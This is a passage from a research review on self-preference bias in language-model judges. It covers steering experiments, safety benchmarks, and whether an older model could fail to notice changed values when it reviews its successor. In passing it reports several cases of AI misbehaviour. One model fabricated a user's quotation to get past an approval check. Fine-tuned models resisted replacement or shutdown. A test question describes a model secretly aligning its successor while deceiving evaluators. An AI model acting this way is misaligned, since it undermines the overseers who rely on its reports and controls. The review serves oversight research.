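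Other recent work suggests likelihood is only one influence on verdicts. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared a judge's preferences between English and Chinese answers with the difference in their perplexity. The correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, and the judge still leaned towards English when the difference in perplexity was held constant. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how strongly it prefers predictable writing as a judge. A model can therefore gain an advantage from writing more predictably even if its judging standards stay the same.

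### What likelihood explains and what it doesn't

If likelihood drives self-preference, a judge should also favour related models and models that imitate it, because they produce similar text. Judges often do. Teachers in Li and colleagues' experiment tended to favour students trained on their answers, and controlling for likelihood reduced the family effect in *Who Judges Matters* by 61%. Recognition alone would not produce this pattern unless judges mistook related models' text for their own. However, related models can also share opinions and standards, so favouring them does not prove that likelihood is the cause.

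*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found no self-preference on average in its blind test. The likelihood explanation also fits this result, because the lists contained none of the judges' own wording, but it does not explain why labels shifted the scores.

Self-preference also rose when judges paraphrased their rivals' answers, although each judge should then have assigned both answers about the same probability. Unless paraphrasing made the rivals' answers worse, likelihood can't explain that rise.

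A better test would change an answer's probability while keeping its quality the same, as *Who Judges Matters* recommends. Sampling more randomly from the model would not be enough, because improbable text is often incoherent.

### Finding and changing a direction inside a model

Researchers can also look for recognition in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. At each layer of the model, every token has a long list of these numbers. To find a direction associated with self-recognition, researchers subtract the average activations for one kind of text from those for another:

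v = average activations for own text − average activations for human text

In steering, researchers add a multiple of v to the model's activations while it runs, which pushes them towards the activations for its own text, or subtract it to push them the other way. Researchers can also remove the direction v from the activations and leave the rest unchanged.

Suppose the lists had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for the model's own text and (1, 1) for human text. The difference is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. If a new text produces the activations (2, 5), adding four times this direction gives (6, 5), subtracting the same amount gives (−2, 5), and removing the component along this direction gives (0, 5).

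Ackerman and Panickssery built their direction from 290 pairs of texts for which Llama 3 8B had correctly identified both its own text and the human one. They then removed the parts associated with answering "A" rather than "B", "Yes" rather than "No", or "I" rather than "he". At the most effective layers and strengths, adding the direction made Llama claim it had written every text, and subtracting it made Llama deny writing any of them. At the main layer they studied, adding the direction had no effect on an unrelated yes/no task, but subtracting it strongly had some effect.

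Removing the direction reduced the share of texts Llama claimed as its own from about 50% to under 30%, so the model normally uses it when making these claims. Steering also worked when the researchers changed only the activations for the text being judged, not those for the answer. Doing this to one text in a pair could switch which one Llama claimed to have written.

However, *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) points out that this steering does not improve recognition, because the model claims or denies authorship regardless of who wrote the text. The direction may also represent something broader than authorship. Cheerful, conversational texts activated it most strongly, while unpleasant or technical texts had the opposite effect. Other chat models often write cheerfully too. When texts had similar lengths, Llama could still distinguish its own from human ones, but mostly not from other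 models'.

Llama's claims of authorship were only weakly related to likelihood. When it chose between two texts, the correlation between their relative perplexity and its choice was never above 0.16, and picking the text with lower perplexity would usually have been more accurate. Llama without post-training could not reliably recognise its own writing. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model learned during post-training what its own output looks like. *LLM Self-Recognition* likewise finds signals in activations that identify a model's own text without using perplexity.

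*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) offers a possible link between the two accounts. In it, researchers steered a model along a direction related to entropy, its uncertainty about the next token. Steering one way moved the probability the model assigned to having written a summary to about 0.99, and steering the other way moved it to about 0.05, for both its own summaries and human ones. But the effect came mainly from activations outside the summary, so it doesn't show that the model claims to have written a text because it finds that text predictable.

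### Steering a judge away from its own answers

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce self-preference. They had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own summaries of 1,000 XSUM articles with GPT-3.5's, and discarded verdicts that changed with the order of the summaries. A majority vote of three outside models (Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) decided which summary was better. The researchers counted Llama's preference for its own summary as justified if the outside models also chose it, and unjustified if they chose GPT-3.5's.

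The researchers made one steering direction by subtracting Llama's average activations for biased verdicts from those for unbiased ones. They made another by repeatedly adjusting a direction until it raised the probability of choosing GPT-3.5's summary in cases of unjustified self-preference. They tested both directions with the summaries' authors hidden and with labels showing which summary was Llama's. The table shows the share of verdicts that each method reversed. Ideally, a method would reverse every verdict in the first column of figures and none in the other two.

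| Method | Unjustified choice of own summary | Justified choice of own summary | Correct choice of GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Average difference, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Adjusted direction, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Adjusted direction, authors labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning on the outside verdicts | 49% | 11% | 8% |

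The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that always chose GPT-3.5's summary would reverse all the verdicts in the first two columns and none in the third. The average-difference directions come close to this pattern, so they seem to push Llama towards GPT-3.5's summary whether or not it is better. When the summaries' authors were hidden, the adjusted direction left more of Llama's justified choices of its own summary unchanged, but it also reversed half of Llama's correct choices of GPT-3.5's summary.

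Suppose 100 verdicts include 20 cases of unjustified self-preference, 40 of justified self-preference and 40 correct choices of the rival's summary. Before steering, Llama is right 80 times. Steering with the average-difference direction while authorship is hidden would lower that to about 55. Fine-tuning would raise it to about 82, even though it would correct only half of the unjustified choices.

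Barzdukas and colleagues also tried reminding Llama of its bias in the prompt. The reminder corrected none of the unjustified choices, but they report that it reversed 88% of Llama's correct choices of GPT-3.5's summary and every justified choice of its own. Those reversals are hard to reconcile with the reminder having no effect on the unjustified choices.

The researchers suggest that self-preference may involve several directions or a more complex pattern. Position bias may also have affected the results. The labels are also a problem, because people agreed with the outside models on only 43.8% of the verdicts labelled unjustified, compared with 80.2% of all 283 verdicts. In more than half of the unjustified cases, people did not agree with the verdict that steering was meant to produce.

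Even a correct label wouldn't show that Llama chose its own summary because it had written it. In later work by much of the same team, Roytburg and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse AlpacaEval answers an average probability of 39.1%, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' worse answers. A direction built from all its mistaken votes for itself would therefore mostly reflect errors it also makes about other models' answers. Applying the direction while Llama compares two summaries by other models would show whether the direction changes self-preference or judgement in general.

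### How far both accounts can be true

Likelihood and recognition could affect a judge's verdicts separately. Likelihood can lead a judge to favour a familiar style even when it doesn't know who wrote the text, and a belief about authorship can change a text's score even when the wording stays the same. Training GPT-OSS to label Qwen's answers as its own raised their ranking, although it did not teach the model to write like Qwen. Likelihood doesn't easily explain that rise, but a learned habit of choosing Qwen's style might.

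Judges could also use likelihood to recognise their own text, in which case the two explanations would partly describe the same process. The weak correlations in Llama 3 8B are evidence against this in that model, but other models may rely on likelihood more.

Researchers could separate the effects of self-recognition and text likelihood by removing the self-recognition direction while a judge compares answers for quality. If the judge's preference for its own text fell but its preference for equally probable text by others did not, recognition would be contributing to the bias independently of likelihood. Ackerman and Panickssery steered claims of authorship, and Barzdukas and colleagues steered preferences, but neither team ran this test. For ordinary judges that see no labels, likelihood has better support because it also explains why judges favour related models. We don't know how much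 of the bias it explains in the strongest closed models, because measuring this requires token probabilities for text the model didn't write.

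## Judging character, values and safety instead of answer quality

In most experiments so far, judges decided which of two answers was better or whether an answer was correct. Developers also ask judges whether a model behaved safely, or whether it has the character they wanted. These questions rarely have an answer key, and a judge that would have behaved the same way may see nothing wrong. Few studies have tested whether judges favour themselves or related models on such questions, and some did so only to check another result.

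### The judge's own character

*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) compared judges whose training had given them different characters. The judges' characters affected the scores they gave to the same stories. But the judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family.

A judge's character can affect results even if the judge favours no model. Suppose a stern judge gives every story two points less than a generous one. Both judges would rank the stories in the same order. But if a developer requires a score of 6 to pass, a story that gets 7 from the generous judge gets 5 from the stern one and fails. Safety tests often use such thresholds.

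Garg wanted to know whether a related model makes a good monitor. Garg cites earlier experiments in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, even when the other models had trained on the same data. That might favour a monitor built on the same base model, but such a monitor could also share the other model's values and blind spots. In Garg's test, judges from the same family as a story's author were no better at recognising the author's character, so they showed no advantage that would offset that risk. Stories reveal character only indirectly, though, since a gentle model can write a cruel narrator. A related judge might do better with a record of a model's actions.

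In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku to play 20 historical figures, who judged one another's answers against a written description of kindness. The judges broadly agreed, with Martin Luther King scoring highest and Lenin and Nietzsche lowest. But they weighed the description differently, on a spectrum from secular figures such as Richard Feynman to religious ones such as Pope Francis. Model family can't explain these differences, because the same model played all 20 judges.

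Chang and colleagues also gave five models the same five personas, including a utilitarian and a Taoist. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in the 25 resulting scores and the underlying model for 21%. A model's score on a set of values can therefore depend more on its instructions than on which company made it.

### Models that score one another against written values

EigenBench ranks models by how well their answers fit a written set of values, called a constitution. Two models answer a question, often one from Reddit, without being told that a judge will compare their answers. The judge reads the constitution, comments on each answer separately, and then picks the better one or declares a tie. It isn't told which models wrote the answers. It compares them in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie.

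From these verdicts, the researchers estimate each judge's trust in each model. Trust is the probability that the judge would pick that model's answer as the best if it compared all the models' answers at once. Each judge's trust therefore adds up to 1. The scores then follow from this equation:

score of model j = Σ (score of judge i × trust of judge i in model j)

A judge with a high score has more influence on other models' scores. Chang and colleagues assume that a model that lives up to a set of values is also better at recognising them in others. They acknowledge that this may not hold for every trait. For example, a model that speaks plainly may not be a good judge of plain speaking, though a kind model is probably a good judge of kindness.

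EigenBench counts a model's trust in itself towards that model's score, so self-preference can raise the score. Suppose three models write equally good answers. Two of them divide their trust equally among all three, but model A gives itself 0.50 and the others 0.25 each, which raises its score from 0.33 to 0.40. A simple average of the three judges' trust would give model A 0.39, so weighting judges by their own scores slightly increases the benefit of self-preference. On EigenBench's final scale, where an average model gets 1500, model A gains about 32 points. With eight models, a model that gave itself 50% more than an equal share of its trust would gain only about 11 points. No model would gain if they all favoured themselves equally.

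It is unclear how often models judged their own answers. The method overview describes the judge as a third model, but the formal procedure allows any model to judge any pair. A model would have a trust score for itself even if it never saw its own answers, because the researchers calculate trust from estimates of what each judge values and how each model tends to answer. In that case, a model's trust in itself could be high because it writes and judges by the same standard, but not because it gave extra credit to text it had written.

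Preference for relatives could also affect the scores. In the test with 25 combinations of model and persona, each combination shared its underlying model with four others. Chang and colleagues also collected human judgements of the models and report that these closely matched EigenBench's. This agreement makes a large distortion less likely, but the comparison doesn't measure self-preference directly.

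### Describing a model's personality

A judge can also describe how a model behaves without rating it. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured 40 traits, such as politeness and humour, in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Each model answered 500 everyday prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each answer with one by GPT-4o and chose the answer that showed a given trait more, unless neither stood out. The researchers turned the choices into a strength between −1 and 1:

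strength = (2 × share of choices for the model − 1) × share of pairs with a clear choice

If the judge makes a clear choice in 60% of pairs and picks the model's answer in 75% of those, the strength is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

Because a Gemini model was describing other Gemini models, the researchers repeated the measurements with Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge. To correct for general disagreement between the two judges, they compared two gaps, as *K-Bench* did, a method called difference in differences. The GPT models are the baseline because they are related to neither judge:

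gap = strength according to the Gemini judge − strength according to the Claude judge

family shift = average gap for the family − average gap for the GPT models

If judges exaggerate traits in their own family, the shift should be positive for Gemini models and negative for Claude models. The average shift was +0.025 for Gemini and −0.016 for Claude. These averages are tiny on a scale from −1 to 1, but positive and negative shifts on individual traits largely cancelled out. The average absolute shift was 0.11 for Gemini and 0.07 for Claude, and the largest was 0.54.

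The results for bold and italic text show how such a shift can arise. The table averages the strengths for each family:

| Models described | Gemini judge | Claude judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (four models) | 0.09 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Gemini (three models) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| GPT (three models) | −0.08 | −0.19 | +0.11 |

The shift for Claude is −0.14 − 0.11 = −0.25, the largest for any trait in that family. Nearly half of it comes from the judges' disagreement about the GPT models. The Gemini models have a shift of about −0.1 even though the two judges agree about them on average. A family's shift therefore depends on which unrelated models serve as the baseline, which is narrow here because it consists of three models from one company.

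A higher strength also isn't always favorable. The shift of 0.54 was for giving conclusions without full reasoning, a trait the Gemini judge rated as stronger in Gemini models than the baseline did. Relative to the baseline, it also described them as more evasive and as giving fewer examples. Human voters in the same study tended to prefer answers with more examples and a less evasive tone, so these shifts don't favor the Gemini models. Findeis and colleagues consider self-preference only a possible cause of the shifts, because the two judges may interpret a trait differently.

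The study provides little evidence about safety. The shifts were close to zero for suggesting illegal activities and for agreeing with users who are wrong, but the answers to ordinary prompts rarely differed in these behaviours. If the answers differ in a trait in only 2% of pairs, the trait's strength can't exceed 0.02 in either direction, however biased the judge is. Prompts designed to elicit such behaviours would be a better test.

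### Verdicts on child safety

Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, used such prompts. Their benchmark has 500 requests that involve a risk to a child, such as a teenager who relies on a chatbot for emotional support or an adult who wants help gaining a child's trust. A safe answer refuses, calms the situation or directs the user to better help. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 (safe) to 5. The researchers then checked whether these judges were more lenient towards their own families, using 7,489 individual verdicts and this regression:

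log-odds of "unacceptable" = judge's strictness + model's tendency to fail + β × same family

"Same family" is 1 if the judge is from the same family as the model that wrote the answer, and 0 otherwise. The estimated β was −0.35, which multiplies the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict by about 0.70. A judge with a 30% chance of rejecting an unrelated model's answer would have about a 23% chance of rejecting an equally risky answer from its own family. The effect is modest compared with the differences between models. In the same regression, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 was 1.83, about five times as large.

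The estimate probably measures self-preference, not preference for related models. The regression seems to leave out Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the only models in the benchmark that were related to a judge but weren't judges. It lists five answering models (the three judges, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2). With 500 answers from each model and three verdicts on each answer, that makes 7,500 verdicts, almost exactly the number in the regression.

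The leniency could arise because a model applies the same standard when answering and judging. GPT-5.4 often refused a harmful request and then offered a supposedly safer alternative that could still help the user cause harm. A model that doesn't class such an offer as harmful may make it when answering and accept it when judging. As in the clinical panel, comparing judges with one another can't show which is right, but the study's human labels for 1,021 answers could help settle this. The judges saw human-labelled examples before scoring each answer, which may have reduced the differences between their standards.

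For the benchmark's final verdicts, the researchers combined the three scores:

combined score = 0.70 × Opus 4.6 + 0.25 × GPT-5.4 + 0.05 × Gemini 3.1 Pro

They chose these weights to match human labels, and an answer fails if its combined score is 1.7 or higher. When all three judges give either 1 or 2, Opus's score alone decides the verdict. An answer fails with a combined score of 1.7 if Opus gives 2 and the others give 1, but passes with 1.3 if Opus gives 1 and the others give 2. Any leniency in Opus therefore has a large effect on borderline answers.

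The two Claude models had the lowest failure rates, 2.3% for Fable 5 and 7.0% for Opus 4.6, while GPT-5.4 had the highest at 58.0%. Opus's large weight doesn't explain this ranking, because when Krishna-Kumar and colleagues removed Opus from the panel, Opus 4.6 still had a relatively low failure rate and GPT-5.4 still had a high one, even though GPT-5.4 was now one of only two judges. Fable 5 is a newer Claude model than Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6's verdicts on it are the closest this benchmark comes to an older model judging its successor, but the regression doesn't appear to include them.

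### Claude Opus 4.1 as a grader of Claude models

Anthropic has used an older Claude model to test newer ones for bad behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that measures how often a model shows a behaviour a researcher describes. A model plans the test and writes the scenarios, then plays the user and simulates any software the tested model calls. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

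Claude Opus 4.1 did all of this for the published results, testing 16 models from several developers, including its own successor, Claude Opus 4.5. The tests covered four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage on instruction, resisting shutdown, and favouring oneself when asked to be neutral. Each model went through three sets of 100 conversations per behaviour, and the main result was the share of transcripts that scored 7 or higher.

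To check the judge, the researchers hand-scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours. Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, the highest of the 11 judges they compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus could plausibly lie between about 0.75 and 0.92. The comparison favoured the two Claude judges, because the researchers had refined the judging prompts to correct those models' mistakes.

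A high correlation doesn't rule out leniency towards other Claude models. If Opus scored every transcript one point too low, its correlation with human scores would not change, and if it did so only for Claude models, the correlation might fall only a little. The effect on the main result could be much larger because of the threshold. If 10 of a model's 100 transcripts deserve exactly 7 and the judge gives them 6, the model's rate falls by 10 percentage points. The researchers found no systematic error in the few cases where Opus and the human scores strongly disagreed, but they do not report separate results for Claude and other models.

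Another test shows that Bloom can catch obvious misbehaviour by a Claude model. The researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 to show one of ten quirks, such as flattery or growing steadily more cheerful, and hid the prompts from the judge. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the normal one for nine of the quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model showed about as often. However, the judge knew which quirk to look for, and strong quirks are easy to see. A fault that the judge shares, or that nobody has thought to describe, would be harder to catch.

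### What Bloom's test of self-preference measures

In Bloom's test for "self-preferential bias", a model chooses the best of several poems, pieces of code or other items of similar quality, one of which the prompt links to that model. Any choice of that item counts as bias, whatever reason the model gives. The test therefore measures the effect of a label, as did the experiments in which judges were told a text was their own.

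The resulting rate needs a baseline, because a fair model choosing at random among three equally good items would pick the labelled one about a third of the time. Gupta and colleagues also didn't vary the order of the items systematically, because they assumed any position bias would affect all conditions equally. That may not hold when comparing models, since position bias differs between them. Anthropic's earlier test for Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided the baseline problem by measuring how much a model's choices changed when an item carried its name.

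The two tests ranked the same four Claude models in the same order, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. Sonnet 4.5 was also the least biased in nearly all further tests, which varied the examples, the conversation length and how much Opus reasoned. The order of the other three models was less stable, especially when Opus's reasoning changed. Opus 4.1 was itself one of the four, but it had little room to be lenient because a transcript usually shows which item the model chose. Deciding whether a model encouraged a delusion requires much more judgement.

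Sonnet 4 showed less bias when it reasoned more before answering, with the largest drop between medium and high effort. With more reasoning, it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own item, rather than choosing the other items more evenly. A model can only do this if it can tell which item is its own, so the finding offers no remedy for a judge that favours unlabelled text because the style is familiar.

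Anthropic's later test of Mythos 5.1 has the same limit because it changed only the name of the model behind a transcript. If a Claude judge excuses conduct because it would have done the same, it will excuse that conduct under either name.

### Checking a safety judge against other families

Companies that build judges know about this risk. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google's guidance on auditing judges warns that they may score related models more highly and miss unsafe answers. To test Opus 4.1 for this, researchers could have it and an unrelated judge score the same transcripts, then apply the method from *Feedback Forensics*:

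leniency = (outside judge's score − Opus's score, for Claude models) − (the same gap for models unrelated to either judge)

Higher scores mean worse behaviour. If the outside judge gives Claude models an average of 4.0 and Opus gives them 3.4, Opus scores them 0.6 points lower. If their averages for unrelated models are 4.5 and 4.3, Opus scores those models only 0.2 points lower, so its extra leniency toward Claude models is 0.4 points. Comparing both judges with human scores for the same transcripts would show which is closer to the truth.

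The transcripts have to stay the same when the judge changes, because in Bloom the model that runs the conversation also affects the result. When GPT-5 ran the conversation, the increasingly cheerful model scored only about one point higher than the normal model, compared with about six points when other models ran it. Replacing Opus throughout would change the transcripts as well as the judge.

An outside judge may also make some of the same mistakes. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that judges apply a rule more leniently when it appears in a longer list. In one example, an answer encouraged a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the answer broke a rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the whole list.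 Every model they tested became less consistent as the list grew, so two judges from different families could agree that an answer is safe because both overlooked the same rule. Asking judges for structured reasoning did not reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did. Checking each rule separately would also avoid the problem, though some lists contain thousands of rules.

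## Whether a predecessor would mistake a familiar style for shared values

In published studies, no older model appears to have judged whether its successor shares its values. A model's values here are the priorities that show in its choices, such as whether it tells a user an unwelcome truth. In Bloom, Claude Opus 4.1 scored its successor Opus 4.5 for four kinds of bad behaviour, but it worked from descriptions the researchers supplied.

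The closest real case is Claude Mythos 5's review of the draft report on the alignment of Mythos 5.1. The review called the draft accurate and candid, but noted that its list of gaps in the automated audit left out some that staff had already identified, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic agreed with the review's broad conclusions. But Mythos 5 was reviewing a report about the newer model, so it did not have to decide from that model's own text whether the two models had the same priorities.

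The worry about familiar style therefore rests on inference from other experiments. The argument has five steps:

1. A successor's text is familiar to its predecessor.
2. Judges rate familiar text more highly.
3. They do so when they judge values as well as quality.
4. A model's style can stay the same while its values change.
5. A successor with changed values may therefore pass its predecessor's review.

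### Familiar wording and higher marks

*Who Judges Matters* showed that judges assign higher probability to text from related models than from unrelated ones, but the related models were from the same generation. There is some evidence across generations: Llama 3 8B assigned about the same probability to summaries by the older Llama 2 13B as to its own. However, that was a newer model evaluating an older one's text, whereas a predecessor would be evaluating a newer one's. Writing habits can also pass between models through training data. Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 partly on synthetic data from other models, which may include older Claude models.

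A developer can also change how a model writes from one version to the next, for example by training it to give shorter answers. The developer can easily check how familiar the successor's text is to the predecessor by comparing the probability the predecessor assigns to that text with the probability it assigns to equally good text by unrelated models.

The evidence that familiar text gets higher marks is moderately good and comes mainly from Wataoka and colleagues' comparison of model judges with people. However, experiments of this kind don't fully separate wording from content. A commenter on an online summary of the study by Panickssery and colleagues points out that agreement with the content could produce the same favouritism.

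This objection matters more for values than for quality. If a judge favours related models because it agrees with them, it will stop favouring a successor on the choices where they disagree. After a change in values, only the judge's preference for familiar wording would still help the successor, and researchers don't know how large that preference is.

### Verdicts on conduct

Judges in CAREBench were lenient towards models from their own families, which is the best evidence that favouritism extends to conduct. However, the judges were probably marking their own answers.

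*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found almost no leniency by a Claude judge toward Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored the same 450 or so transcripts from alignment tests on a scale from 1 to 5. The Claude judge rated Claude models above the others, but so did GPT-5.2, by 0.39 points, and Gemini 3 Pro, by 0.35. After an adjustment for how each judge used the scale, only 0.01 points of extra credit from the Claude judge remained. This is strong evidence against a large general bias, but weaker evidence about how a model would judge a successor with changed values, because the comparison averages over all the Claude transcripts. If the Claude models mostly acted as the Claude judge would have, the judge had few chances to excuse a Claude model that didn't.

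Tests on misaligned models come closer to that situation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for emergent misalignment, used Llama 3.1 70B as one of its two judges, although other Llama models had written some of the human-labelled answers. In a check for family overlap, agreement with the human labels dropped by 0.103 for the Llama judge and by 0.043 for the other judge, GPT-4.1 mini. It dropped by almost 0.3 for two rejected candidates. The researchers found no clear evidence that family overlap had inflated the Llama judge's agreement. Still, its drop was more than twice GPT-4.1 mini's, and agreement with people is an imprecise measure of leniency, because a judge that was lenient toward a few related models could still agree with people on most answers.

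A predecessor might also know that it is judging its successor, which adds the effect of a label to the effect of style. For Claude models, the label's effect on conduct scores seems small. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that naming Claude as a transcript's author made Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 more lenient by under 0.2 points out of 10, and the older Haiku 4.5 by more. However, these prompts did not identify Claude as a successor, and a model might react differently if it knew it was assessing its replacement.

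### Changed values in the same style

A small amount of training can change a model's priorities. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned five open models on short dialogues that defined the model's "I" as its weights (its trained parameters), the running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each definition was taught with 1,200 dialogues, which contained no preferences or value judgements. Models trained to identify with their weights then rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. Models trained to identify with the running process rejected ending it 52 points more often, while resistance to most other changes fell.

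This kind of training could leave much of a model's style in place. Each model wrote the reasoning for its own training examples, so that fine-tuning would change its usual way of reasoning as little as possible. But the reported effects are on the models' choices, so they don't show how familiar the retrained models' text would be to the originals.

A change in values may also leave ordinary behaviour unchanged. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams that didn't know the objective to investigate the model. The researchers were concerned that a model could behave well for the wrong reasons if it understood how people test it. A predecessor that reads only the successor's answers would face the same difficulty, even if it had no bias towards familiar style.

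Actual versions of a model differ in ways that bear on values. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert false claims it judged low in harm. It was also less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that newer Claude models object to being retired much less than older ones do, though the essay is advocacy against current retirement practices. Style probably changed between these versions too.

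The best objection is that style and values overlap. A caveat is part of a model's style, but it also shows that the model puts accuracy ahead of a smooth answer. If a successor stops warning users about risks, its text becomes less familiar as well as less careful, so even a judge that responded only to familiarity might give it a lower score.

The argument is stronger for changes that show mainly in actions. In one case, Anthropic's monitoring caught Fable 5.1 making up a quotation from the user to get past a check that required the user's approval. Such cases were very rare. To notice one, a judge has to compare the quotation with what the user wrote, and a familiar tone in the surrounding text doesn't prompt it to do so.

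### What a higher pass rate would cost

An invented example shows how much damage a familiar style could do. Suppose 1,000 successors go through a review, 10% of them have changed values, and the unchanged ones pass 90% of the time. The share of passing models that have changed is:

changed share = c × p / [c × p + (1 − c) × q]

Here c is the share of all successors that have changed, p is the pass rate for changed models and q is the pass rate for unchanged ones. If changed models pass 20% of the time, 20 of them pass along with 810 unchanged ones, so changed models make up 20 / 830, or 2.4%, of those that pass. If a familiar style raises their pass rate to 50%, that share rises to 50 / 860, or 5.8%.

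In the worse case, the review would still be useful because it would cut the share of changed models from 10% to 5.8%, but it would miss half of the changed models instead of a fifth. The share would be only slightly different if familiar style also helped unchanged models. If their pass rate rose from 90% to 95%, the share of changed models would be 5.5%.

A jump from 20% to 50% is much larger than any bias researchers have measured in judgements of conduct. It multiplies the odds of passing by four, whereas the family effect in CAREBench would multiply them by about 1.4. In the example, the CAREBench effect would raise the pass rate of changed models from 20% to 26%, and their share among passing models from 2.4% to about 3.1%.

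Small effects can add up if each approved model judges the next. If each generation has a 2.4% chance of accepting a changed model, the chance of at least one unnoticed change over five generations is about 11%. At 5.8%, it is about 26%. These figures assume constant rates, but the rates may shift because a changed model that passes becomes the next judge and applies its changed values. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls a change in the criteria for judging updates evaluator drift. It also warns that revising an evaluator on outputs it previously selected may reinforce its blind spots.

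### When the predecessor's own values are the standard

Most studies of favouritism compare a judge with outside judges. A difference suggests bias because they are all answering the same question about quality. A predecessor deciding whether its successor shares its values is answering a question about itself, so outside judges can't settle it by giving their own opinion of the successor.

Suppose an older model gives patients a blunt prognosis when they ask for one, and its successor does the same. The older model approves of 80% of the successor's answers, while outside judges, which prefer a gentler approach, approve of 65%. The 15-point difference would count as favouritism in a study of quality. Here it could be correct, because the successor really does share a priority that the outside judges lack. Part of it could also be credit for familiar wording:

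extra approval = credit for values that outside judges don't share + credit for familiar style

The comparison with outside judges gives only the total. Adding more judges would measure that total more precisely but wouldn't separate its two parts.

One way to avoid this problem is to judge the successor against a written standard instead of the predecessor's values. Developers usually want a successor to follow their specification, whatever the predecessor would have preferred. A test question in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) treats a model as misaligned if it secretly aligns its successor with its own values while making evaluators believe that the successor follows the official specification. Under a written standard, a predecessor is wrong to approve of a successor's departure from the specification, even if it departs in the same way. Outside judges also become useful again, because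 everyone applies the same text. Chang and colleagues use a written constitution in this way for EigenBench.

A written standard still needs interpretation, and models from one family may interpret it in the same way. The blunt prognosis could comply with a rule that requires honesty but break one that requires compassion. The developer may also have changed the standard on purpose, so a predecessor trained on the old standard might reject a successor for following the new one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore calls for standards that people can test independently of the rule under revision, and for a way to tell authorised changes in human goals from unauthorised drift.

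If the aim is continuity with the predecessor, researchers can compare how the two models behave in the same situations instead of asking the predecessor to rate its successor. A high rating for honesty means little if the two models make different choices when honesty has a downside. The comparison needs no judge where the choices are easy to classify, such as whether an agent reports a failed test. However, it covers only the situations that researchers thought to include, and similar behavior can have different causes.

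### Rejecting a successor that writes differently

If a predecessor favors a familiar style, it should also mark down an unfamiliar one. It might then reject a successor that has the same values but gives shorter answers, uses fewer caveats or explains its reasoning in a new way. There is some evidence for this from authorship labels, since judges marked down lists of story constraints when a prompt attributed them to another model.

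In the example with 1,000 successors, suppose the unchanged models all write in a new style and pass 70% of the time instead of 90%. The review would then reject 270 unchanged models instead of 90. If 20% of the changed models still passed, they would make up about 3.1% of passing models, up from 2.4%, because fewer unchanged models would pass.

Repeated rejections would also give the developer a reason to train successors to write like their predecessors. This would raise the pass rate without changing the models' values, and it would remove a cue that might have prompted a closer look. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models a related danger. In the simulation, each of a model's beliefs has a score on an alignment test and a real effect. Repeated testing can spread deceptive beliefs through a population of models because selection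 is based on the test result.

### What a related model may know

The case for a related judge is that it may understand the successor better than an outsider can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has information about its own behaviour that another model can't learn from examples. They asked a model to predict a property of its answer to a given prompt, such as the answer's second character, whether a number would be even, or whether the model would choose the option that made more money. They then ran the prompt separately and compared the real answer with the prediction.

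Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same kind of examples about the first. The table shows accuracy on types of prompt that did not appear in training.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
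|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More examples did not close the gap either. In a separate test, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 of them.

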